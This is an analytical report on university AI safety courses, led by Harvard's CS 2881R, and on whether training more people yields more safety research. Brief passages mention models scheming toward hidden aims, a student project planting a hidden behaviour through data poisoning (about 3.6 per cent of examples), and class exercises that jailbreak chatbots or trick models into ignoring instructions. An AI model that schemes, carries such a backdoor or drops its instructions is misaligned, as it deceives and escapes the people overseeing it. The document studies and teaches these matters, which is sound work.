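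Guests taught part of the course. Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr of Anthropic spoke about attacks and security. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research covered scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims. Barak didn't want guests to repeat talks they had given elsewhere, so he tried to fit each talk to what the students had learned so far.

At most meetings, a group of volunteers also presented a small experiment for about 15 minutes. The experiment that the syllabus suggested for the second week is a compact lesson in reinforcement learning. Students take a list of 10,000 notable people and give each person i a score sᵢ. A program then picks a person with this probability:

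p(i) = exp(sᵢ) ÷ the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all 10,000 people

The program puts "You are" and a person's name in front of a test question. If the model tends to answer better with that name, the program raises the name's score and picks it more often. When all the scores are equal, each name has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked. If one name's score rises to 5 while the others stay at 0, that name becomes about 148 times as likely as any other (exp(5) ≈ 148). PPO, which ARENA teaches, belongs to the same family of methods.

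Barak had worried that groups wouldn't have time to produce anything, but the experiments went well. He wanted students to present failed attempts, because researchers usually hear only about the finished product. The presentations didn't count towards the grade, though they clearly took a lot of work.

### Projects and money for computing

Students did a mini-project and a final project, mostly in groups of two to four. For the mini-project, they reproduced a result from one of five papers and added a variation, such as a different model or prompt. For the final project, they could extend a similar replication or try to answer a new question. Each group wrote a one-page proposal and met a teaching fellow, then submitted a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster.

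The course reimbursed each group up to about $50 for the mini-project and $500 for the final project, but most groups spent much less. Even if all 19 final projects had used the full amount, they would have cost only $9,500.

The head teaching fellow thought replications were a good way to assess students, because a paper's main graph is hard to reproduce but easy to check. The required variation stops students from just running a coding agent on the original code, though better AI tools may soon make the variation too easy as well. Barak encouraged students to use AI as much as they could and expected more ambitious projects in return. Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests a risk in this policy, since the programmers who handed all the coding to AI did badly on the quiz afterwards. A short oral exam on each group's code would show whether its members understood what they had submitted.

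### One project: can a model notice an injected concept?

Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) includes a replication called "Feeling the Strength but Not the Source". Anthropic had reported that its models could sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers had inserted into their activations. The students tested whether a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, could do the same.

As in the steering experiment on formality, a researcher adds a list of numbers representing a concept, such as "ocean", to the model's internal numbers. The researcher then asks the model whether it notices anything unusual and, if so, what it is. The answer "ocean" would count as a success if the word wasn't in the prompt.

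The students reproduced the effect, with their model succeeding 20 per cent of the time, but the result was fragile and depended on how they worded the prompt. The model was better at judging how strongly they had added the concept, and was up to 70 per cent accurate. How far this exceeds chance depends on the number of strength levels, because guessing would be right half the time with two levels and a quarter of the time with four. The students concluded that the model had partial introspection, limited to narrow tasks and sensitive to the prompt.

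This is useful work for a term. The head teaching fellow argues that many AI safety papers report trying something that worked, and that universities can find out when such results don't hold. The students showed that the original effect doesn't require a huge model and that a single prompt is weak evidence for it.

Other groups chose different subjects. One tested how often language models invent case law when they draft legal complaints for people without lawyers. Another trained 175 copies of a model on data with different amounts of poisoned examples. The hidden behaviour reached 50 per cent activation when about 3.6 per cent of the data was poisoned, but near this threshold the same data produced the behaviour in some runs and not in others.

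### What students said in the official evaluation

Harvard (2025) received 44 responses from the 65 enrolled students. Not everyone answered every question, so the overall rating comes from 35 students. The ratings run from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent).

| What students rated | Answers | CS 2881R | Department average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Course materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
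| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on their work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |
| Usefulness of Barak's feedback on assignments | 16 | 3.94 | 4.37 |

The high overall rating probably isn't just a result of which students answered. The 30 students who gave no overall rating would have had to average about 3.5 to bring the whole class's average down to 3.99.

But a satisfaction score doesn't measure what students learned. They might enjoy famous guests, free coffee and a light workload without becoming better researchers. None of the 32 students who rated the difficulty found the course very difficult, and 10 found it easy or very easy. One student warned future students not to expect to learn more machine learning. The students also weren't a typical class, because they had done an assignment in August to get in, so the department average is a poor guide to how they would have rated another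 course.

Of the 32 students who were asked whether the course had affected their study or work plans, 18 answered "very much so" or "quite a bit" and one answered "not at all". These answers don't show which way their plans changed or whether the students acted on those changes. One student who wasn't very worried about AI praised the course but kept the same research interests.

The projects are better evidence of skill because outsiders can read them. But Harvard has no comparable work from before the course, and some students arrived with research experience. The staff could have assigned a replication similar to homework zero at the end of term and had graders mark both without knowing which was which.

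### What the teachers would change

Barak's main worry was the balance between philosophical discussion and technical work. He called the course a "tasting menu" that covered too many topics to go deeply into any of them, but wasn't sure he wanted to change that. He also admitted that he managed time badly. One group exercise ran so long that he had to postpone that week's experiment.

The head teaching fellow recommended starting the final projects earlier, since students had only about a month for them, and also publishing grading rubrics in advance, checking the reading a little more strictly, and giving credit for the weekly experiments. Students had asked for much of this. Several had found out about the projects late, and one complained that the class used Slack, a reading website, Google Forms and a personal website but never Harvard's own system.

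Some students wanted problem sets or more technical lectures, which could also have given them more feedback. With two main assignments in a term, students had few chances to learn from their mistakes.

### A teacher who also works at OpenAI

Barak raises the conflict of interest himself in the Harvard syllabus and invites students uneasy about it to contact him, the other staff or the school's administration. He adds that he would consider the course a great success if its graduates worked in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

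A reader of a later account of the course raised a more fundamental objection. OpenAI has written that it wants to develop AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. The reader considered this extremely dangerous and feared that courses taught by people close to OpenAI would dismiss the danger and focus on short-term harms that embarrass AI companies. Another reader replied that the connection to OpenAI wasn't a problem in itself, as long as Barak told students how controversial it was to work with a leading AI company. This reader was more concerned that people with stronger fears about AI rarely get to teach such courses, because few of them hold posts in computer science.

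The objection is only partly right, because Barak devoted a whole class to recursive self-improvement and another to scheming, with guests from independent research organisations. But of the 11 guests he named in the syllabus and in a reply to readers, eight worked for AI companies, including four for OpenAI. Inviting speakers from several companies makes a course less partial to one of them, but it gives students little chance to hear why no company should be building such systems.

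One student complained in the official evaluation that the course treated industry research "as gospel" and left too little time to challenge the speakers. The student also thought that recording nearly every class for YouTube discouraged controversy. Most of the others disagreed, and 27 of the 29 who answered felt comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics. Barak could keep recording the lectures for online viewers but stop the camera during discussions.

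### Debates, quizzes and homework at other universities

In Peter Henderson's *COS 598A* at Princeton (2025), two panels of students debate papers each week for 30 to 45 minutes. One student presents a paper in at most eight minutes, two criticise it as hostile reviewers would, and two defend it. Critics who call the experiments unconvincing have to specify which experiments are missing.

The audience scores the paper from 1 to 10 before and after the debate, and the teachers share both results. If the average falls from 6.5 to 5 after a critic describes a missing comparison, the class can see that the criticism changed people's minds. A persuasive speaker could cause the same drop with a weak argument, so the scores don't show who was right. Still, the format would give the dissatisfied Harvard student much of what they found missing.

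Students in Stanford's CS120 take a weekly quiz on the lectures and required readings (Stanford, 2024). They also write two peer reviews, whose quality counts for a tenth of their grade. The final project can be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations, so students who can't program well can still complete it. The quizzes check that students have done the reading, which Harvard's staff wanted to enforce more, but they don't test whether students can design an experiment.

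Yu-Xiang Wang's course at UC San Diego is narrower. *Safety in Generative AI* (Wang, 2025) divides it into how generative AI works, its risks, and watermarking, which hides a pattern in AI-generated text or images that software can detect later. Watermarking takes up three classes and existential threats only one (UC San Diego, *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI*, 2025). Students program an attack on an image classifier in class and try to get a chatbot to break its rules.

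Students at UC San Diego also hand in eight homework assignments in groups of four, so they get more regular practice than Barak's students did. A student who understands little can go unnoticed in a group, but everyone takes a closed-book quiz at the end. The company Thinking Machines gave students access to its model-training service, and UC San Diego promises that this support doesn't affect course content or grades.

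| Course | What counts towards the grade |
|---|---|
| Princeton, spring 2025 | Project 50%, debates 35%, participation 15% |
| Stanford, autumn 2024 | Project one third, peer review one tenth, and the rest presumably quizzes |
| UC San Diego, autumn 2025 | Homework 40%, project 25%, final quiz 25%, reading log 5%, participation 5% |

The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) has a more traditional format. From April to July 2026, three instructors offered master's students a weekly two-hour lecture and a two-hour exercise class, for six credit points. The exercise class gives students regular practice without taking up lecture time.

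### Seven weeks in Japan without programming

In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) describe a course for students who may not be able to program. They taught it in 2024 to 35 students, including exchange students and undergraduates, at a private science and engineering university in Japan. They reported the results at AAAI 2026, a major AI conference.

The class met on seven Wednesday mornings for three and a half hours each time. A typical session had 100 minutes of lectures or invited talks, an hour of group discussion and half an hour of presentations. Students began with the basics of machine learning and moved on to alignment and evaluations. For the midterm, each group chose a failure, such as a chatbot inventing facts, and proposed a way to test for it and reduce it. For the final project, they planned a fuller evaluation that covered who might be harmed and what would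 count as success.

The university sent all 35 students an anonymous, voluntary survey at the end of the course, and 19 responded. The survey had two open questions and five questions answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Three of the scaled questions were about how far students had achieved the course's aims in machine learning, its applications, and reasoning about ethics and safety. The other two were about satisfaction and how actively students had taken part.

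Sixteen of the 19 said they had at least somewhat achieved the ethics and safety aim, and two said they hadn't achieved it at all. Sixteen were also satisfied with the course. Tan and colleagues conclude that their approach is "both feasible and effective", but the survey supports only the claim that it is feasible. They acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to respond and that the survey can't show what caused any gains. They didn't test students before and after the course, and nobody graded the final reports blind.

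One group's project later became a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, another AI conference. Tan and colleagues rightly call this anecdotal. The example shows that a course without programming can lead to research, but this was one of seven groups, and its members may have had unusual experience.

Some students asked for coding, and others wanted fewer guest talks and more discussion. Tan and colleagues plan to add short videos for beginners and five-to-eight-minute demonstrations, where an instructor might trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The demonstrations would make model failures more concrete, but students still wouldn't learn to run an evaluation. The course therefore suits future managers and officials better than people who want the kind of job ARENA trains people for.

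### What a university adds

University courses can require far more time than student clubs. Harvard students reported an average of about five and a half hours of work a week outside class, which comes to about 107 hours over 13 weeks when class time is included. This is more than three times as long as BlueDot's technical course and over six times as long as the reading group that MAIA runs at MIT. Students earn credit for these hours, as they do on the French ENS courses, and 14 of Barak's students reported that the course met a degree requirement.

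Grades and mandatory attendance give students a reason to continue when they are busy. They can also encourage students to do what the rubric rewards, but the Harvard staff tried to make grades less important. The head teaching fellow thought this worked because most students were graduate-level and wanted to learn, and doubted that the course would have gone as well with undergraduates.

Professors can also supervise a student after the course ends, while a volunteer facilitator can recommend a topic but usually can't supervise a doctorate. Professors know when a newcomer is about to rediscover a result from a neighbouring field. At Harvard, 23 of 30 students gave the course the top rating for pointing them towards a possible dissertation topic or research lab.

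University courses may also reach people who would never join an AI safety group. Barak taught lawyers and engineers as well as scientists, and was glad to hear from people outside the "SF bubble". But in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, by Jay, Natalia and Atticus, one of the three students says he helps run Harvard's AI safety group. He took the course partly to learn about threats he might have overlooked.

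### What slows universities down

Good project courses need a lot of staff. Barak had four teaching fellows for 65 students, yet feedback was one of the lowest-rated parts of the course. Students wrote that one fellow did most of the work. The head teaching fellow also reported spending a great deal of time on the course, although later editions should take less because the structure already exists. A department copying the course would need someone similar, and people with that experience can often earn more in industry.

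New courses normally need a department's approval and a place in the timetable. A professor can sometimes avoid a long wait by using a general "topics" course, whose subject changes from year to year. Harvard officially lists CS 2881R under "Topics in Foundations of ML", so Barak may have done this. The professor can also easily drop the subject to teach something else.

Syllabuses age quickly too. Nearly all the papers Princeton suggested for its spring 2025 debates were from 2024 or earlier, before many of today's systems existed. In the Stanford (2025) timetable for CS120, the first four lectures have the same titles as the year before, though their content may have changed. Barak avoided this by choosing very recent papers, sometimes published the same week, but students then got their readings late, and some wanted more notice. A course could set its assignments and grading before term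 and leave one reading each week to be chosen later.

### Where the courses borrow and what they give back

Before writing his syllabus, Barak asked for ideas on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. In *Call for suggestions*, he said he had never managed to teach from someone else's material and wouldn't adopt a whole curriculum. An employee of Redwood Research, who admitted to being biased, recommended spending much of the course on scheming and suggested a report by Joe Carlsmith. Barak's class on scheming listed that report among its resources and hosted Redwood's Shlegeris as a guest, though Barak may have planned both anyway.

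Borrowing can also bring in a community's blind spots. The Stanford teachers note that white men in rich countries wrote much of the literature on existential risk, and they deliberately chose readings from a broader range of scholars.

Barak's students published weekly notes and results. *CS 2881r* (habryka, 2025), a page on LessWrong, collects these posts, including a student's further experiments on emergent misalignment. Readers can use the notes to choose which three-hour recordings to watch, and students can show their published work to employers. Other courses share less. Stanford posts slides and some recordings, but only its own students and staff may audit the class.

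The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026), taught by Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto, already uses Barak's notes, along with notes from Toronto and Cornell. It also recommends Hendrycks's textbook and the Iliad Intensive Curriculum. The course covers the mathematics of AI safety, including games between programs that can read each other's code, like the FairBots in Levine's problem. It has 60 places, in person or on Zoom. It is free for students at the institute's sponsoring and affiliated universities and costs others C$500.

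### Courses in 2026–27

Barak is teaching CS 2881R again this autumn. According to Barak (2026), the programme begins with an introduction and a class on AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, followed by one on training. The fourth class, on recursive self-improvement, has the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as guests. For economics, Barak replaced OpenAI's chief economist with two academics, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, so students hear a little less from AI companies. Students still publish notes on each class, and several of the students writing them are second- or third-year undergraduates. Their results will help test the head teaching fellow's doubts about teaching the course to undergraduates.

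The Toronto course runs from September to December 2026. Scott Niekum taught UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026) in spring, and UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026) lists the course again for autumn. He focuses on how AI systems can learn from people's demonstrations, preferences and feedback.

There may be more than these three courses in autumn 2026, because nobody seems to have published a full count. Tan and colleagues compared nine programmes and workshop series around the world, but they describe their list as illustrative. They also describe Princeton's course inconsistently. In the text, they report that students do coding projects that repeat or extend safety papers, but in their table they rate the course's practical work as "limited".

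More courses may follow, because a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving has invited professors and graduate students at research universities to run their own versions of Barak's seminar and has said they might help with administrative costs. This help could pay for some of the staff time that new courses lack, but it would make university teaching depend partly on the donor that already supports many student groups.

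## Whether more teaching produces more safety research

People who fund and run AI safety courses generally want more of them. They reason that only two to three thousand people work on a problem that could end in catastrophe, so each additional person matters a great deal. Free material costs almost nothing to copy, and taught courses can also be cheap. TARA's first run cost under A$1,000 per participant. They also believe that many able people have no clear way to enter the field. TARA's organisers describe a gap between introductory courses, which don't offer practical training in subjects such as reinforcement learning, and fellowships such as MATS, which expect applicants to have technical skills already.

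### The argument for expansion

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) makes the argument in more detail. Bergal works for Coefficient Giving, on a team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on catastrophic risks. She compares a researcher who spends a short period on research with one who spends it persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of safety work. Persuading the friend is usually the better choice if people's careers are easy to influence, because it adds decades of work.

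In 2023, Bergal's team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours, by 20 per cent. Only six people named MATS, and five named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course.

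Bergal warns that the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when both of those programmes were new. Some respondents came from organisations that recruit for the field, and all of them knew a funder was asking. The survey also left out people who joined a group or took a course and then did something else. Eighty-two respondents credited a university group, but nobody knows how many members those groups had in total, so the survey can't show how often a group changes someone's career.

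### A workforce of 100,000 by 2030

BlueDot Impact calls for 100,000 full-time workers by 2030 "to prevent worst-case scenarios", but doesn't explain how it chose that number. It could have listed the main problems and estimated how many people each one needs. It has done part of this for stockpiling protective masks for pandemics, where it found fewer than ten people working full-time.

If the field has 2,500 people in late 2026, it would have to grow to about two and a half times its size every year to reach the target of 100,000 by late 2030. Doubling every year would bring it to 40,000. If each person cost $150,000 a year, including overheads, 100,000 people would cost $15 billion a year, a hundred times what Bergal's team gave away in 2025, so governments and AI companies would have to pay for most of these jobs.

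According to TARA's organisers, BlueDot also plans to teach the fundamentals of AI safety to 100,000 people over four and a half years, or about 22,000 a year. BlueDot reports that it trained 400 people in 2022 and 3,500 in 2024, so its courses have grown quickly before. Employing 100,000 people would be much harder than teaching them.

Most of those 100,000 people would not end up working in the field. At the rate of BlueDot's 2022 round, about 31,000 would, or about 5,800 excluding people who already wanted such a career when they applied. Even the lower figure may be too high for a mass course, since BlueDot still counts only hundreds of alumni in the field, though many of its learners finished too recently to have changed jobs.

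### What safety organisations say they need

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarises answers from 38 people who run organisations working on advanced AI. They had the most trouble finding people who could be excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Junior technical researchers were not on the list.

The same leaders recommended BlueDot's courses more often than any other preparation. Several said that, except in technical research, talented people or those with one to three years of relevant experience could be ready for a job after one BlueDot course or a fellowship. An introductory course may therefore be most useful to people who already have another useful skill, such as running an office or drafting legislation.

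Job advertisements support part of this. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board. For leadership posts, employers most often wanted management skills together with experience in operations, strategy or policy, and research skills mattered less. AI companies often wanted information security, which none of the main open curricula teaches in depth. The advertisements don't show which posts employers struggled to fill.

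Employers hiring for technical work want people who need little help. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes the ideal engineer as someone who can turn vague requirements into a working system, and the ideal research lead as someone who has already taken studies from question to publication. Many employers would accept a strong record from outside AI safety if the applicant had thought seriously about the risks. The employers are mostly small organisations that can't match the salaries of large technology companies, so they look for people with other reasons to join. BlueDot uses these findings to recommend its own AGI Strategy course, so it has a reason to stress that applicants need to have thought about the risks.

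MATS found more demand for technical skills when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical organisations particularly wanted "iterators", researchers who can quickly run experiments within an existing line of research. Interviewees still valued the kind of machine-learning training that bootcamps provide, but they also wanted people who could navigate large existing codebases, which ARENA's short, self-contained exercises don't teach. The hardest skill to find was research taste, the ability to choose a promising question, keep the project to a sensible size and drop what isn't working.

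O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts which areas of technical research deserve funding. Each expert rated areas they knew from 1 to 5 for importance and for how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. They multiplied the average ratings, so monitoring AI agents scored 4.67 × 4.22 ≈ 19.7 out of 25. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Most areas had only a few ratings, but this ranking is a reason to improve ARENA's evaluation week, which participants found less polished than the others. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend "targeted talent programs" because they believe the field lacks skilled researchers, though they list a lack of funding as a separate obstacle.

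These sources agree that the field needs more people, but few of the people it needs are beginners. Most of the evidence comes from small groups of leaders whom the interviewers chose, and MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews.

### When mentors and jobs are the limit

The people MATS interviewed saw the shortage of senior researchers as a major limit on technical organisations. A senior researcher can supervise only a few newcomers well, and organisations can't immediately get more senior researchers by spending more money. Organisations with nobody to spare for training therefore hire people who can work alone from the start. They trust a reference from a respected colleague more than an interview, a degree or even a publication, because a bad hire would take up time they don't have. Some large organisations had people who could supervise more staff but couldn't get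 internal approval to hire.

An invented example shows why this matters for courses. Suppose that 100 people finish a technical course and are ready for a research fellowship, but the fellowships have only 40 mentored places. Half of those who get a place become researchers. The number of new researchers is then:

researchers = 0.5 × the smaller of (finishers, places)

| Qualified finishers | Mentored places | New researchers |
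|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 20 |
| 200 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 | 80 | 40 |

Doubling the number of places adds 20 researchers, but doubling the number of finishers adds none. More finishers would help if there were too few to fill the places. With 30 finishers and 40 places, for example, teaching ten more people would fill the ten empty places and produce five more researchers.

Application figures suggest that places are scarce, but don't prove it. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in its summer 2026 round, and ARENA's ratio is similar. But if only 100 of the 2,200 were ready for research, MATS would be short of qualified people. It sent about 600 applicants to the final stage, but it chose them by rank, so the figure doesn't show how many met a fixed standard. Some other fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that suitable applicants are scarce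 for those programmes.

A shortage of jobs after fellowships may also limit how much safety research more teaching produces. Research fellowships will probably train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, nearly as many as the whole field employs. Some of them already have jobs, will return to a degree or will take a second fellowship. But unless the field grows very quickly, many of the others won't find a job in it, and more graduates from introductory courses would only increase the competition.

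Supporters of expansion expect more money to solve this. One reader of Bergal's post predicted that donors connected with Anthropic would soon give much more to AI safety, and that funders would then have trouble finding good people and projects. Because both take time to develop, the reader wanted to start training people immediately. This is a reasonable argument for preparing early, but it depends on a forecast about donations. Training beginners now would also do little about the shortage of mentors, since someone who starts a first course today won't be a senior researcher in two years.

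### What a larger pool can add

A fellowship with more applicants can be more selective. In the invented example, suppose that choosing 40 people from 200 applicants instead of 100 raises the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent. The 40 places would produce 24 researchers instead of 20.

That gain depends on whether organisers can recognise the best applicants. BlueDot's ratings in 2024 were only slightly better than chance. Some of the people MATS interviewed said that even three-month fellowships often fail to separate independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. They suggested a standard written assessment from each fellow's mentor. Some wanted four-week work trials, which would let them test four or five times as many people but produce less research.

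Employers may also overlook part of the applicant pool. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a reader complained that people who know little about recruitment often run hiring, and that they favour candidates they already know because they fear making mistakes. An organisation that hires this way gains little from another thousand applicants and would gain more from work samples that strangers can submit, which is one reason 80,000 Hours' respondents urged newcomers to publish their work.

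A better reason to expand is that some people who finish a course go on to create places for others. Ryan Kidd took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course and then joined the pilot round of MATS. He sent a MATS organiser a document on how to improve the programme, joined the team and now runs it with a colleague. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research after doing MATS in 2023, and told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". One person like Kidd or Hobbhahn could matter more than dozens of typical graduates. But Bergal says she chose these stories to support her case, and they don't show how rare such people are.

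This argument also has a gap, because more finishers don't automatically mean more potential mentors. In the example, 20 people become researchers whether 100 or 200 finish the course. The additional 100 finishers help only if some of them create mentored places without first getting one. If two of them started organisations with five mentored places each, there would be ten more places and five more researchers a year.

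Course organisers who want this effect should recruit people who could plausibly start an organisation. BlueDot Impact has begun to do this. Its AGI Strategy course attracted 15 founders, each of whom had raised at least $1 million for earlier ventures, and BlueDot invited a handful of them to residential weeks to work on ideas for safety companies. It is also testing a programme for experienced entrepreneurs, in which its staff research a problem and then look for someone to solve it. An organiser with a limited budget may get more research from ten places for people who can hire and supervise others than from a hundred places for first-year students.

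### Where alumni work

ARENA's organisers worried in 2023 that their teaching could also speed up work on AI capabilities. The risk is greatest if a course mainly trains engineers for product teams.

The best available data on where alumni work can't settle whether more teaching produces more safety research. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 answered. It warns that alumni who stayed involved or did well were more likely to respond. Combined, its cohort results, which cover 106 respondents, put about 95 per cent at an AI safety organisation and 81 per cent at a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most advanced models. The two groups must overlap a great deal, perhaps because MATS counts a safety researcher at Anthropic in both. Elsewhere on the same page, MATS puts the share at safety non-profits and companies at 50 to 80 per cent or more.

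We also learn little about what someone does from their employer's name. MATS found in its interviews that frontier companies separate safety research from building its results into products. An engineer doing the product work might have to reduce a model's harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. This work makes the model both safer and easier to sell. A better survey would ask alumni which team they work on, what they did last month and whether they would have been at the same company without the course.

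Defenders of the courses can reply that AI companies already have plenty of engineers. Anthropic alone had about 2,000 employees in 2025. Another hundred engineers would have increased its staff by 5 per cent, but would have added 16 per cent to the 620 technical safety staff counted that year. If graduates split evenly between safety and ordinary development, safety would grow proportionally more. This argument is weaker for people with rare skills, such as experts in training large models, whom a company couldn't easily replace.

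The alumni survey also asked what people had gained from MATS:

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

Skills were the most common answer, but CVs, connections and references together had 75 mentions. This distinction matters for whether training increases research. New skills let someone do work they couldn't do before, but a stronger CV may only help them win a job that another good applicant would otherwise have taken. References can still be valuable, because they help employers choose the right person and may persuade a cautious employer to hire at all.

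### AI agents and junior researchers

Courses that teach people to write research code could lose much of their value if AI agents take over that work. Organisations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They had already found that senior engineers get more out of AI agents, because senior engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell it how to improve. Junior engineers often accept such code, and someone has to rewrite it later.

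Most of the technical organisations also expected "connectors", who create new research directions, to become more valuable within two years. These are predictions, and the same organisations currently want iterators. A reader who asked how well MATS's previous report, from 2024, had held up was told that MATS hadn't formally checked.

Tests of AI agents provide thin evidence for the same conclusion. In two case studies reported in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. If this pattern is general, newcomers will still be useful for deciding which experiment would answer a question and whether a result means what it seems to mean, though two cases can't show how long that will last.

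Readers of Bergal's post disagreed about what automation means for recruitment. One guessed that about half of those who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and so would spend less on introductory courses. Another replied that people with good AI tools no longer need years of experience to contribute. A third had seen some students do useful work within a year of getting involved. A fourth thought that most of the benefit comes from helping other people understand the risks, which doesn't require research skill.

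Automation could make the shortage of mentors worse in the long run. Senior researchers usually begin as junior ones, so if organisations stop hiring juniors because agents are cheaper, they will save supervision time now but have fewer people to promote later. Training programmes could keep a route into the field open by giving beginners some senior work earlier. For example, a teaching assistant could give a pair of learners an agent's finished experiment with a flawed design and ask them to find the flaw and propose a better test. Learners would still need to write some code by hand, because judging code is difficult without that experience.

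### Hiring engineers who already have the skills

Instead of training beginners, funders could hire people who already do machine-learning research. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, looked for such people in IT consultancies. They screened 2,121 companies and found 403 that offered machine-learning services, with about 3.3 million employees in total. They used keywords and language models to classify LinkedIn CVs, and estimated that 1,121 employees were capable of technical machine-learning research, compared with 620 technical staff in the 2025 count of the safety field.

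The estimate is very uncertain, with an 80 per cent interval from 252 to 3,165. The researchers were looking for about one employee in 3,000, and in tests their method accepted about 7 per cent of unsuitable CVs. Without correction, that error rate would produce more than 200,000 false matches among 3.3 million people. Their result therefore depends heavily on the statistical model that corrects for these errors. The method also fails badly on some companies outside consulting. For example, it found only nine machine-learning researchers at Anthropic, which is far too few.

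Schons and colleagues also tested eight firms on a three-day task in July and August 2025. The firms had to extend an existing method for removing dangerous knowledge from a language model and build the new version into a set of tests. Three firms scored above 90 per cent and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional one and three earned none. The researchers had approached 97 companies, so the eight that took part were probably keener than most, and perhaps better.

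AI agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 attempted the same task eight times each and always scored between 30 and 40 per cent. Companies have released much stronger models since, so a funder choosing between consultants and agents today would have to repeat the test.

The consulting firms charged between $45 and $350 an hour, except for two that did the trial for free. At 2,000 hours a year, one consultant would cost between $90,000 and $700,000. Training a beginner costs far less, but a beginner also needs a salary afterwards, and months of a senior researcher's attention before becoming productive. A consultant can start immediately and leave when the project ends, so consultants suit projects with a clear goal, such as building an evaluation that someone has already designed.

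Consultants still need senior safety researchers. Even the most competent firms wanted an outside expert to choose the goals and direct the research. But directing experienced engineers probably takes less time per person than teaching newcomers, so one senior researcher could get more done.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues for recruiting mid-career professionals directly, especially for communications, operations and management. It proposes about a week of reading and a weekend workshop, followed by a grant and an introduction to potential co-founders. Nobody has shown that this much preparation is enough, but 80,000 Hours found that one introductory course can be enough for many jobs outside technical research. Open curricula suit this group well because an experienced manager could read selected chapters of the AI Safety Atlas in a week, without competing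 with students for a place on a course.

### How to measure a counterfactual effect

MATS is in a good position to make the comparison Thomas-Walters suggested, between applicants just above and just below the admission line, because it scores applicants. In its summer 2026 round, MATS calculated this score for people applying to do experimental research:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

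MATS based the technical execution score on machine-learning engineering (50 per cent), software engineering (30 per cent) and mathematics (20 per cent). It also lowered the research scores of applicants whose experience was less relevant to the projects they chose. The roughly 600 highest-scoring applicants went on to the final stage.

Applicants ranked 599th and 602nd are probably almost identical, so a later difference between people just above and just below the line would be due to how they were treated. But MATS makes only about 120 offers, and few people near rank 600 receive one, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the fellowship itself.

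The cutoff between offers and the waiting list is a better place to compare applicants. Mentors rank their final applicants, make offers to the top ones and put others on a waiting list. MATS could compare the last person each mentor chose with the first on the waiting list. With about 100 mentors, this would give at most about 100 pairs per round.

Some people decline an offer and some on the waiting list get in later, so a simple comparison would understate the effect. Researchers can correct for this:

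effect of attending = difference in results ÷ difference in attendance

Suppose that 90 per cent of people offered a place attend, and 20 per cent of those on the waiting list eventually do. Two years later, 54 per cent of those offered a place and 40 per cent of those on the waiting list are doing safety research. Dividing this 14-point difference by 0.70, the difference in attendance rates, gives an effect of 20 percentage points. This assumes that an offer makes no difference to people who don't attend, which may be slightly wrong, since an offer from MATS looks good on a CV.

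A part-time introductory course probably has a smaller effect, so detecting it takes more people. Suppose 10 per cent of borderline applicants would enter the field without BlueDot's course and 15 per cent with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, BlueDot would need about 680 people in each group, whom it could recruit over several rounds.

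BlueDot could also admit some applicants by lottery, which would give more reliable evidence than comparing applicants near the admissions cutoff. It would accept the clearly strong applicants, reject the clearly unsuitable ones and draw lots among the rest. This would lower the quality of those admitted only slightly, because BlueDot has had trouble telling those remaining applicants apart. The result would apply only to borderline applicants. The strongest applicants might benefit less from the teaching because they would succeed without it, or more because they can make better use of it.

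Whoever runs such a study should look up everyone's later work in public sources rather than rely on a survey, since people who left the field are less likely to answer. They should also measure more than job titles, for example by having independent researchers rate a sample of each person's published work without knowing who took the course.

Even a perfect lottery study could show that a course greatly benefits its graduates when the course adds no researchers to the field. In the invented example, fellowships have 40 places and produce 20 researchers. If a course made its graduates much more likely to win those places, the lottery would correctly show a large benefit for them. But they would be taking places from other applicants, and the fellowships would still produce 20 researchers.

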